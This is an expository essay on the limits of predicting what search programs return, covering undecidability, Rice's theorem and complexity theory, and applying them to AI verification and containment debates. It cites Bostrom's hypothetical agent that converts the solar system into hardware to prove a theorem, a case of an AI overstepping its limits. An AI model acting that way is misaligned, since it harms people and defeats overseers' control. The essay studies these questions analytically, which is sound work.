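# Predicting what a search program finds: undecidability, complexity and computational irreducibility as limits

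## What it means to predict the result of a search

A search program generates or improves candidates until one meets a stated criterion, then returns that candidate. Route planners and theorem provers work this way. Loosely speaking, so does neural network training, which adjusts a program until it scores well enough. People who rely on a search often want to know what it will return before they run it. Results from computability theory (the study of what programs can compute at all) and complexity theory (the study of how much time, memory and other resources computation takes) limit how far such predictions are possible.

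The difficulty appears even in a program that a beginner could write. The program goes through the even numbers in order, starting at 4, and looks for two primes that add up to each. It finds 4 = 2 + 2, then 6 = 3 + 3, then 8 = 3 + 5, and continues. If it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes, it prints that number and stops. Each test takes a finite time because only finitely many primes are smaller than the number being tested.

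Nobody knows whether this program returns anything. Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is equivalent to the claim that it does not. *Some discussions on the Goldbach conjecture* (2023) describes the conjecture as unresolved, although computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10^18. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi published that computation in 2014, and *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) still uses it as the benchmark.

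In this search the criterion is "not a sum of two primes", and the result, if there is one, is the number that the program prints. A predictor is a second program that takes the search program's code and input and answers a question about the result. A predictor that simply runs the search and reports what happens is of no use. The interesting ones take a shortcut, which means they answer in substantially fewer steps than running the search.

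A proof can sometimes show what a search will find without anyone having to run it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the primes thin out, is false exactly if the divisors of some whole number above 1 add up to more than a certain formula allows. A program can therefore search for such a number, just as the other program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers over it and announced the next day that the steps were valid. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve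 their hardest problems* points out that a person still has to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis. If it is, the proof shows that the search for a counterexample would run forever.

The result of a particular search can be predicted with mathematics specific to that search. The limits apply to general methods that would predict the result of any search.

### Four questions about a result

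"Predicting the result" can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

- Does the search end? For Goldbach's search this is the whole mystery.
- Exactly what does it return? Anyone who can answer this can also say whether the search ends, since "nothing" is one of the possible answers.
- Does the result, if there is one, have a given property? Some answers here come free. Goldbach's search can only return an even number, because it never tries an odd one, and the number must exceed 4 × 10^18, because people have already run the search that far. Whether it would be divisible by 3 is much less clear.
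- How likely is the result to have the property?

If a search draws its candidates at random, or takes its input from a stated distribution, the probability of a result is a fact about that randomness. Goldbach's search contains no randomness, so a probability can only express how confident somebody is. *Some discussions on the Goldbach conjecture* infers from the checked cases that large even numbers are very likely sums of two primes. The count alone is weak evidence, since 4 × 10^18 cases are a vanishing share of infinitely many. The argument is stronger if it also considers how the number of possible splits grows. A large even number can be split in far more ways than a small one, and primes become rarer only slowly, so the expected number of splits into two primes keeps growing.

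### Why no program settles every halting question

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. It is undecidable, which means that no single program answers it correctly for every program and every input. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

1. Suppose that somebody has written a decider, H. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H always finishes, and it correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs forever".
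2. A program is a piece of text, and a piece of text can serve as input. So H must also work when the input x is the text of p itself.
3. Now write a new program, D. It takes a text p and runs H on the pair (p, p). If H outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops at once.
4. D has a text of its own. Call it d, and run D on d.
5. The first thing D does is to run H on the pair (d, d), which is the question whether D stops on d. If H outputs "stops", D loops, and H was wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops, and H was wrong again.

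H therefore fails on at least one case it was supposed to cover, so no such H can exist. The proof assumes only that H is a program, that it always answers, and that it is always right. H could be slow, contain a neural network, or use mathematics that nobody has discovered yet. If any of the three assumptions is dropped, the contradiction goes away. For example, a decider that may output "don't know" can exist, though the proof doesn't show how often it would have to do so.

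The word "undecidable" applies to an infinite family of questions, never to a single one. Suppose one program just prints "it ends" and another just prints "it runs forever". One of them correctly predicts the result of Goldbach's search, though nobody can say which. If a program stops, running it for long enough will show this, but no amount of running will show that a program never stops.

Considering only searches does not avoid the difficulty raised by programs like D, because every halting question is also a question about a search. Take any program p and any input x, and write a search whose candidates are the step numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its criterion is "p, started on x, has stopped by this step". To test the candidate 500, the search runs p for up to 500 steps and checks whether it has stopped, which always takes a finite time. If p stops, the search returns the step number at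 which it stopped. If p never stops, the search never ends. A predictor that could decide for every search whether it ends would therefore solve the halting problem, as H was supposed to, which is impossible. A predictor that could give every search's exact result is impossible for the same reason. Properties of the result cannot be predicted in general either, because Rice's theorem extends the conclusion to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

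### Easy to check, hard to find

Many searches that people run have a finite list of candidates, so they always end. A correct predictor always exists for these searches, because running the search is one, and the remaining question is how much computation prediction requires.

The standard example is satisfiability, often shortened to SAT. Here is a small formula with three variables, each of which can be true or false:

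(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or not c)

Each bracket, or clause, rules out one of the eight possible assignments. The clause "a or b or c", for example, fails only when all three variables are false. Four assignments satisfy the whole formula, namely those in which one variable or all three are true. A search that starts with every variable false and changes c first rejects its first candidate and returns its second, in which only c is true. A search that starts with every variable true returns its first candidate. The variable a is therefore false in one result and true in the other, although both searches use the same formula and the same criterion, so a predictor has to take the order of the candidates into account.

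A program can easily try all eight assignments of three Boolean variables, but n variables have 2^n assignments, and at n = 300 that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking a single assignment is still quick. Complexity theorists have built their main classes around this difference between checking one assignment and searching through all of them.

P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that for an input of size n, the number of steps grows no faster than n^k for some fixed k. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. For satisfiability, the proof is the satisfying assignment. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of splitting a large number into its prime factors, which seems hard, while anyone can confirm the factors by multiplying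 them. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, and it was still open when Quanta Magazine wrote about it on 3 December 2026.

PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, since a program can try the possible short proofs one after another and reuse the same memory for each. It also includes questions in which "there is" and "for every" alternate, as in a two-player game. The order of these phrases can change the answer. In the formula above, for every choice of a and b there is a value of c that makes the formula true, but no single value of c works for every choice of a and b. When there are many variables and many alternations, nobody knows a short proof that would settle such a question in general, and most researchers expect PSPACE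 to be larger than NP.

Theorists compare problems using reductions, which are quick translations that turn any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast method for B then gives a fast method for A, so if A has no fast method, B has none either. Suppose B is 3SAT, which is satisfiability with at most three entries per clause, and an instance of A contains the longer clause "a or b or c or d". We add a new variable z and the clauses "not a or z", "not b or z" and "a or b or not z", which together force z to have the same value as "a or b". We then replace the long clause with "z or c or d". Every assignment to the original variables fixes z, so the new formula has as many solutions as the old one. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use this method to carry results about general formulas over to 3SAT. The earlier rewriting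 of halting questions as searches was also a reduction.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. 3SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. This is why results about satisfiability matter beyond logic puzzles.

People have proved less of this than the subject's confident tone suggests. For example, in 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which solving 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero. Theorists then based many other lower bounds on it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that is slightly faster than the hypothesis allows, with a running time of 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))). Brunner and colleagues accept the refutation, while *Monotone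 Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) more cautiously refers to preprints that claim one.

There is no practical effect so far. In the model of *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), no algorithm of this design gains anything on general 3SAT below about 2^6000 variables, and a formula of that size can never be written down. The effect on theory also seems modest. Brunner and colleagues instead assume an older, weaker conjecture by Stearns and Hunt (1990), that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. They show that many of the old lower bounds still hold under it, with a tiny loss in the exponent.

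P ≠ NP remains a conjecture, though most experts believe it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that a proof in November of an algebraic analogue (Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP) raised it to 96%. The undecidability of halting, by contrast, is a theorem, so no future algorithm can overturn it. The claim that a finite search has no shortcut usually depends on a conjecture, although a few lower bounds on running time, such as the time hierarchy theorem, do not.

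Hardness in this sense also concerns the worst case, the most difficult input of a given size. Most inputs can still be easy. A claim about the typical case has to specify the distribution the inputs come from. For example, if a large formula is drawn at random with as many three-variable clauses as variables, a simple routine nearly always solves it. The routine finds a variable that appears only with "not" or only without it, sets that variable to satisfy every clause containing it, deletes those clauses, and repeats. Other distributions produce formulas that this routine fails to solve. An NP-completeness proof doesn't show which of these distributions resembles the searches people want to run.

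### Why anyone wants the prediction

Prediction hardly matters for a search that only returns a proof. An AI model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, as Hindustan Times remarks, but this does the mathematician little harm because only arguments that pass the Lean check count. Prediction matters more when the search returns something that acts, such as a plan or a program, because whoever is responsible for the system would like to approve or refuse what it finds before it takes effect.

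Understanding AI recalls a scenario from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI agent given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. The plan meets the criterion, which requires a proof but doesn't restrict how the agent gets it. The person in charge has to decide beforehand whether to approve the plan, and so needs the answer to a property question: does the plan that this search will return do anything unacceptable?

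When a system searches for programs, it is difficult to predict which program it will find, and even someone who has that program may be unable to tell what it will do when it runs.

There are three barriers to predicting search results in general. The undecidability of halting and its extensions mean that no single predictor can be right about every search. According to complexity theory, even when a search is certain to end, working out which solution it will return may take more computation than is feasible. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes, including some with very simple rules, are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no substantially shorter way to find their later states than to follow the steps.

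People who still want assurance have three options. They can design the search to return a certificate with its result, which is extra data that lets a simple checker confirm a claim about the result. They can make a coarse prediction, which covers only some general feature of the result instead of the exact result. Or they can accept a probability, which may come from sample runs or from a mechanistic estimate, a figure for the program's average output deduced from the program's structure.

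## Undecidability as a barrier to any general method of prediction

Some researchers have concluded from the halting problem that nobody can build a general verifier for AI systems, meaning a program that can always correctly determine whether a given system is safe. Their argument rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It also applies to search programs, because such a verifier would have to predict, for example, whether a search will return a harmful plan.

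### Rice's theorem

A program returns an output on some inputs and may run forever on others. The function it computes specifies which output, if any, each input leads to. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on this function, so two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it, however much their code differs. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

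By Rice's theorem, if a property of programs is semantic and non-trivial, no program can always tell from the text of an arbitrary program whether that program has the property. The proof reduces the halting problem to deciding the property.

1. Suppose that somebody has written a decider for the property. Let E be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that E lacks the property. (If E has it, swap "has" and "lacks" throughout, since a decider for one question also answers the other.)
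2. The property is non-trivial, so some program Q has it.
3. Take any program p and any input x, and write a new program N. Given an input y, N first runs p on x and ignores y. If that run stops, N runs Q on y and returns whatever Q returns.
4. If p stops on x, N computes the same function as Q and therefore has the property. If p never stops on x, N never returns anything, so it computes the same function as E and lacks the property.
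5. The decider's answer about N therefore settles whether p stops on x. Since p and x were arbitrary, the decider would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Nobody has to run N at any point. The decider only receives its text.

The theorem applies even when the property is vague, because the proof uses only two behaviours, Q's and E's. People may disagree about whether many plans are harmful, but agree that flooding a town is harmful and that returning no plan is harmless. A predictor that got those two cases right and gave arbitrary answers on all borderline cases would still solve the halting problem.

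A more intelligent predictor doesn't help either. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* makes this objection to thought experiments in which one AI reads another's source code and works out how it will decide. If the AI doing the reading is itself a program and has to be right about any code it might be given, the theorem applies to it too.

The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code, such as whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, which another program can easily check. It also doesn't cover questions about a fixed number of steps. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops on a given input within that limit. And for many properties, one of the two answers can be confirmed by running the program, while the other can't be confirmed in general. If a search is going to return a harmful plan, running it in isolation for long enough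 will reveal the plan, but if it has returned nothing so far, no amount of running will show that it never will.

### A search that returns a harmful plan if a program halts

The same construction works for searches. For any program p and input x, we can write a search whose candidate number n is the plan "wait n seconds, then open the floodgates above the town". The search accepts candidate n if p, started on x, has stopped by step n. If p stops at step 700, the search returns the plan with a wait of 700 seconds. If p never stops, the search rejects every candidate and returns nothing. The search therefore returns a harmful plan if and only if p stops on x, so a predictor that could determine whether any given search will return a harmful plan would solve the halting problem.

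If a search is certain to end, anyone can find out what plan it returns for a given input by running it in isolation. But whether it returns the flooding plan for at least one input is still undecidable. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs p on x for n steps, and returns the flooding plan if p has stopped by then and a harmless plan otherwise. This program ends on every input, and it returns the flooding plan for some input if and only if p stops on x. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes building only systems that are certain to halt, and this result limits what people can gain by doing so.

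### The harming problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known application of this reasoning to AI. It defines the harming problem as deciding, for any program R and any input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. The containment problem combines this decision with a control procedure that blocks R if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no.

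Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T (the simple model of a computer from Turing's own proof) and an input I. It runs T on I and, if T stops, carries out an explicit procedure that harms humans. T can't harm anyone itself because it has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly if T stops on I, so a program that solved the harming problem would solve the halting problem. This is almost the proof of Rice's theorem, but the direct reduction also covers harm that a program does while it is running. Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to such harm because it isn't a property of the function the program computes. The reduction would cover Bostrom's agent, for example, which produces a harmless proof of the Riemann hypothesis but converts the solar system into hardware to find it.

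Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best human minds). They assume that it can simulate any Turing machine, that its possible inputs include everything such a machine could run, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every instance.

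With this assumption, the argument can apply to a single program that has many possible inputs. An example is an interpreter that has access to the floodgates and runs whatever code people type into it. It is one fixed program, and no predictor can be right about all its inputs. However, being able to simulate any program is much weaker than running whatever program the input contains and then acting on the outcome. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a man can work through any program by hand, but that doesn't mean he will act on the result.

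The definition of containment is also demanding, because a control strategy has to stop the system whenever there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. The theorem rules out a controller that sorts every case correctly, but not one that blocks every harmful program and some harmless ones. The crudest such controller blocks everything, and a better one would allow only the programs it can prove harmless. Its usefulness would depend on how many harmless programs it refuses, which the theorem doesn't determine.

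Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues moved some way in this direction themselves. Their 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* called containment impossible in principle. The published version says this only of "total containment", and adds that in the best case people will have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, made a much stronger claim to the public, that the researchers had shown it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI. In the release Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, explains that a containment algorithm might halt its own operations, and that nobody would then know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. The operators could solve this by setting a deadline,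 such as an hour, and treating silence after it as a refusal. They would always know what to do, though they would sometimes refuse a harmless program.

### How much follows about guarantees

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has drawn the broadest conclusions. He and Mario Brcic surveyed impossibility theorems relevant to AI in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021). They classify both "uncontainability" (the result of Alfonseca and colleagues) and "unverifiability" as corollaries of Rice's theorem. They conclude that nobody can ever prove 100% safety, but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable.

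The first half of this goes further than Rice's theorem, because some programs may have a proof of safety even if no algorithm can decide the safety of every program. Brcic and Yampolskiy's second reason is that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. A proof about a program applies to the world only if the proof describes the world correctly. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to the safety of bridges and has nothing to do with undecidability.

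Yampolskiy's earlier argument in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) also concerns certainty. Trust in a proof depends on trust in its checker, which must itself be checked, so confidence can keep growing but never reaches 100%. This regress affects every proof in mathematics, including machine-checked ones such as the proof of the four colour theorem. If several checkers had verified a proof that an AI system was safe, few people would ask for more.

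In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that people cannot stay safely in control of a superior intelligence. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge the limits of his proof. It concerns explicit control, under which the AI carries out every order literally, and it relies on self-referential orders such as "disobey this order". They note that it would also rule out control over any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even a person's control over himself. The proof therefore can't show that AI presents a special danger.

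### Two preprints from 2026

Two preprints, each by a single author, try to turn these ideas into a more complete theory.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned, meaning that they meet a stated standard of behaviour, can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that any two of these properties can be achieved together.

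For ordinary feedforward networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units, checking whether the outputs satisfy a given condition is NP-complete, so no sound and complete procedure can be tractable unless P = NP. For systems that can carry out arbitrary computations, the problem is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models can't strictly carry out arbitrary computations, because their context windows are fixed and their numerical precision is finite. The relevant limit for them is NP-hardness. This is a worst-case result, and it rules out a tractable procedure only if P ≠ NP, a conjecture that hasn't been proved.

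The other theorem states that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete, because it can test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that each output 1 whenever the input is greater than the system's own threshold θ, which is between 0 and 1. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with thresholds 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a tester who never tries an input there can't distinguish the aligned system from the misaligned one.

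Agarwal's definition gives the verification procedure the system itself, but the proof only lets the procedure try inputs. A procedure that can read the system can just compare θ with 0.05, which is sound, complete and very fast for this family. This theorem therefore shows only that testing a system from the outside has limits. The theorem about NP-completeness and undecidability is still enough to establish that the three goals conflict.

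Agarwal also tested a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval bound propagation, a fast, sound method that tracks the range of values each layer can produce, certified sub-squares covering up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the conflict, but the network is small enough to check exactly. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut the square into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear within each piece, so the lowest output lies at a corner of some piece, and a program can quickly check every corner. The inconclusive answers reflect how rough the fast method is, and don't show that no better method exists.

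The preprint's theorems show only that no fast procedure certifies every aligned system and no others. Although the title suggests that no system can have a certificate, Agarwal describes several tools that issue valid ones for some systems on bounded sets of inputs.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. He represents self-modification as a rule that takes the text of any program and returns the text of its next version. His theorem states that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its safety status stays the same after one modification, provided three conditions hold. The conditions are that what the next version computes depends only on what the current version computes, that the program that never returns anything counts as unsafe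 and remains unsafe after the modification, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these conditions, keeping the same safety status is a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies.

The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions from it that don't follow. One is that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and determine whether its next version will be safe. His own example contradicts this. In it, a program counts as safe if it stops on every input, and the rule for modifying programs deletes every answer except the one for input 0, so every modified program is unsafe. An algorithm that always prints "the next version will be unsafe" is therefore always correct. The undecidable question in this example is whether the current program is safe.

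Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, which he therefore classes as narrow AI. But suppose a program is safe if it stops on every input and always returns an even number, and each modification adds 2 to every output. The program keeps changing what it computes forever, but the theorem doesn't apply because this rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. He accepts that restricting the permitted modifications can have this effect, but counts it as a loss of generality. How large that loss would be for a real system is an open question.

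A weaker version of his claim is true. Under the same definition of safety, a rule for self-modification can take the program's output on input 0 and use half of that number as the serial number of another program p. On input y, the next version returns 1 if p stops within y steps, and otherwise returns the current version's output on input 0. If the current version is safe, the next one is safe exactly when p never stops. So under some rules of self-modification, no general method can predict whether safety will last, even for programs that start out safe, although the prediction is trivial under other rules.

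### Verifying one program instead of all programs

A month after the paper on containment appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published an objection, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER points out that Rice's theorem is about a procedure for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about a particular program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, researchers have formally verified an operating system. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, since its designers could build it not to. It adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is a claim about how often such programs arise, which the theorem does not settle.

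The objection refutes the claim that computability theory makes AI safety impossible, but it doesn't show that safety is easy. CSER accepts that complex programs can have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

Defenders of the impossibility claim can answer that single programs are sometimes hard to predict too. Alfonseca and colleagues point to Turing machines with only five states, where a state is roughly one line of the machine's program. In 2021, people believed that about 40 of these machines would never stop but could not prove it. The example now supports CSER's position, because in 2024 the volunteers of the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none of them stops, using both general methods and proofs tailored to individual machines.

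A better example is a program that searches all possible proofs from ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), the standard axioms for mathematics, for one that ends in a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the search runs forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZFC can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that this search runs forever. As Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson stress in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), this is one specific program, while the halting theorem is about all programs at once. They also built an explicit machine that ZFC can't prove runs forever. According to the survey *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009, with later updates), it has 7,918 states and looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs that ZFC can't prove.

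The argument about the contradiction search has a small gap. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that the search runs forever, but it might still prove the false statement that the search stops. To exclude this, *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) uses a stronger assumption, ω-consistency. Consistency is enough for a different program, based on a 1936 idea of the logician J. Barkley Rosser. This program searches the proofs from ZFC for a proof that the program itself stops or a proof that it never stops, then does the opposite of what the first such proof concludes. If it found one, its steps could be turned into a ZFC proof of the opposite conclusion, and ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove either that this program stops or that it never stops.

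These programs show that a verifier that accepts only proofs from ZFC can't settle the outcome of some individual searches. They don't show that the outcome is unknowable. Most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, and anyone who does can already predict correctly that the contradiction search will return nothing. Adding the consistency of ZFC as an axiom turns that prediction into a proof, though the enlarged system still can't settle some other searches. CSER could also fairly reply that nobody needs to approve a search like this before using it.

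### Computers with finite memory

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory and no outside input can be in at most 2^m different states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps without stopping, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from there it will repeat itself forever. Halting is therefore decidable for any real machine by running it for 2^m steps, because if it hasn't stopped by then, it never will.

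Gumbau Mezquita answers with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any program, one can write a logical sentence describing a finite grid whose rows record the program's successive steps, ending with the step at which it stops. Such a grid exists if and only if the program stops. Deciding whether a finite grid of any size satisfies the sentence would therefore decide whether the program stops, so no algorithm can do it for every such sentence. A guarantee that has to hold on computers of every finite size is thus also undecidable. He concedes that an exhaustive search settles the question for one fixed finite system. That is all the owner of a particular computer needs, unless the system can acquire more hardware without any known limit.

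The number of steps is the more serious difficulty. With only 300 bits of memory, the bound is 2^300 steps, far more than any computer could run. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes, the bound has about 41 billion digits. Many programs halt or begin repeating themselves long before the bound, but even a short program can run for a very long time before it halts. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps and a six-state machine, found in 2010, that takes more than 10^36534 steps.

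The exhaustive method is slow but needs little memory. It stores the m bits of the machine it is simulating and a counter of about the same size. Deciding whether a program halts within a given amount of memory is therefore in PSPACE, and is in fact PSPACE-complete. If P ≠ PSPACE, as most researchers expect, no predictor can decide this in polynomial time for every machine. Gumbau Mezquita makes the stronger claim that, under this assumption, some safety specifications have no sub-exponential check even on one fixed finite system. That doesn't follow, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential, including those of the new 3SAT algorithms.

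## The cost of predicting which solution a search returns

Even when a search is certain to end, a predictor is useful only if it is faster than the search itself. For some searches, theorists can prove that no predictor is much faster, and for many others this follows from conjectures that most experts believe.

### A search that contradicts its predictor

A simple example is a search with only two candidates, the words "red" and "blue". Its input is a piece of text r, which it treats as a program. To test a candidate, it runs r on r's own text for up to a million steps, and it accepts the candidate unless r outputs exactly that word within the limit. It tries "red" first, so it returns "blue" if r outputs "red" within the limit, and "red" in every other case.

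This search always ends. Suppose that a program P can predict, in at most a million steps, which word the search will return on any input. The text of P, which we can call p, is a possible input to the search. On input p, the search runs P on p to get P's prediction, then returns "blue" if the prediction is "red" and "red" if it is "blue". P is therefore wrong about p, so no predictor that takes at most a million steps is right about every input.

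This is Turing's argument with a time limit added. A beginner could write the search program used here, whereas the contradictory program D in Turing's proof could not exist because it needed an impossible decider as a part.

The search takes longer than a million steps because running one program inside another takes extra steps. If the search spends 50 of its own steps on each step of r, testing one candidate takes about 50 million steps, and testing both takes about 100 million. A predictor allowed slightly more than that can always be right by running the search. So a predictor that is always right might still be up to a hundred times faster than this search, but not more.

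Adding a line to P that gives the right answer on input p doesn't help, because the corrected predictor has a different text and fails on that text. P also fails on infinitely many inputs, because adding a comment to P's text doesn't change what the program does, and P is wrong about every such variant.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general version, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. It replaces the million steps with a budget that grows with the length n of the input. For example, there are yes-or-no questions that a program can answer within about n^4 steps but that no program can answer within n^3. There are also questions that a program can answer in about 2^n steps but that no program can answer in polynomial time.

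The theorem also applies to predicting arbitrary programs with a time limit. Here the question is whether program p, started on x, outputs "blue" within T steps. Because T can be written in digits, a few hundred characters can set a limit of 10^300 steps. Every question that some program can answer in exponential time is easy to rewrite in this form, so by the time hierarchy theorem, no predictor can answer all questions of this form in polynomial time. This conclusion requires no unproven assumption, but the same conclusion for programs with a memory limit requires assuming that P differs from PSPACE.

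The red-and-blue search is contrived because its criterion involves the predictor. Nobody has used this method to show that a search people want to run is hard to predict. For ordinary searches, theorists instead use reductions, whose conclusions depend on conjectures.

### The first solution in a fixed order

An exhaustive search for a satisfying assignment tries a formula's possible assignments in a fixed order and returns the first one that satisfies it. Predicting whether the search will return anything is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and predicting which assignment it will return is at least as hard.

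One way to measure the difference is to count calls to a hypothetical subroutine that instantly answers any satisfiability question. One call determines whether the search returns anything. Finding the first solution takes one more call for each variable. The formula in the first section is true when exactly one or all three of the variables a, b and c are true. If the search tries false before true and changes c first, the first solution it finds has only c true.

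1. Is the formula satisfiable? Yes.
2. Is it satisfiable with a false? Yes, so a is false in the first solution.
3. Is it satisfiable with a and b both false? Yes, so b is false too.
4. Is it satisfiable with all three false? No, so c is true.

With n variables, this takes n + 1 calls. Predicting the first solution is therefore in FP^NP, the class of functions that a program can compute in polynomial time using such a subroutine. Mark Krentel proved that the problem is also complete for FP^NP, which means that no other problem in the class is harder, as Buhrman, Kadin and Thierauf explain in *Functions Computable with Nonadaptive Queries to NP* (1994).

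The proof relies on the order in which the search tries values. Suppose a program calls the subroutine k times, and each question may depend on the earlier answers. For any such program, we can write a formula whose first k variables are guesses at the answers, with "yes" coded as the value that the search tries first. The formula accepts a guessed "yes" only if later variables hold a satisfying assignment that proves it, but it accepts a guessed "no" without proof. The first solution therefore has "yes" for the first question exactly when a proof exists, so its answer to that question is correct. This means the second question is the one the program would actually ask, and the first solution answers it correctly for the same reason, and so on through all k questions. Predicting the first solution therefore gives the answers to all k NP questions.

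Predicting only one variable's value may be no easier than predicting the whole solution. In *The Complexity of Computing Optimal Assignments of Generalized Propositional Formulae*, Reith and Vollmer (1998) showed that, for each restricted kind of formula they studied, finding the first or last solution is either possible in polynomial time or complete for OptP, a class of optimisation problems. Deciding whether a particular variable is true in that solution is likewise either in P or complete for P^NP, the yes-or-no version of FP^NP.

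A fast method is known for deciding whether a formula with at most two entries per clause is satisfiable. Fixing the value of a variable never makes a clause longer, so the predictor can use this method as the subroutine in all n + 1 calls. If the formula requires the first variable to be true, the exhaustive search rejects 2^(n−1) assignments before it reaches a solution, while the predictor needs only polynomial time.

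The difficulty also depends on which solution the search is designed to return. Buhrman and colleagues cite Seinosuke Toda's result that finding the middle solution in the order is complete for FP^PP, a class believed to be larger still. Finding the middle solution involves counting how many solutions come before it. Buhrman and colleagues also give evidence that finding a solution with as many false variables as possible is easier than finding the first one.

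### Where a step-by-step method ends up

Most searches for good solutions check only some of the candidates. A local search starts with one candidate, looks at its neighbours (the candidates that differ from it by a small change) and moves to a better one. It stops when no neighbour is better. The final candidate is a local optimum, though a much better candidate may exist elsewhere.

A pivoting rule determines which neighbour a search moves to when several are better. Suppose five candidates in a row have scores 5, 2, 1, 3 and 0, and a search starts in the middle. If it always moves to the best neighbour, it goes right to 3 and stops. If it moves left whenever that improves the score, it passes through 2 and stops at 5. Both results are local optima, so predicting which one the search will return requires taking account of the rule.

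The standard algorithm problem is to find the local optimum that a local search reaches, given the instance, the starting candidate and the pivoting rule. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced it in 1988, and also defined the class PLS (polynomial local search), which covers the easier task of finding any local optimum by any method. Ganian, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compare the two problems in *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima*. Checking a candidate's neighbours is enough to confirm that it is a local optimum, but confirming that the given search reaches it may require following the search step by step.

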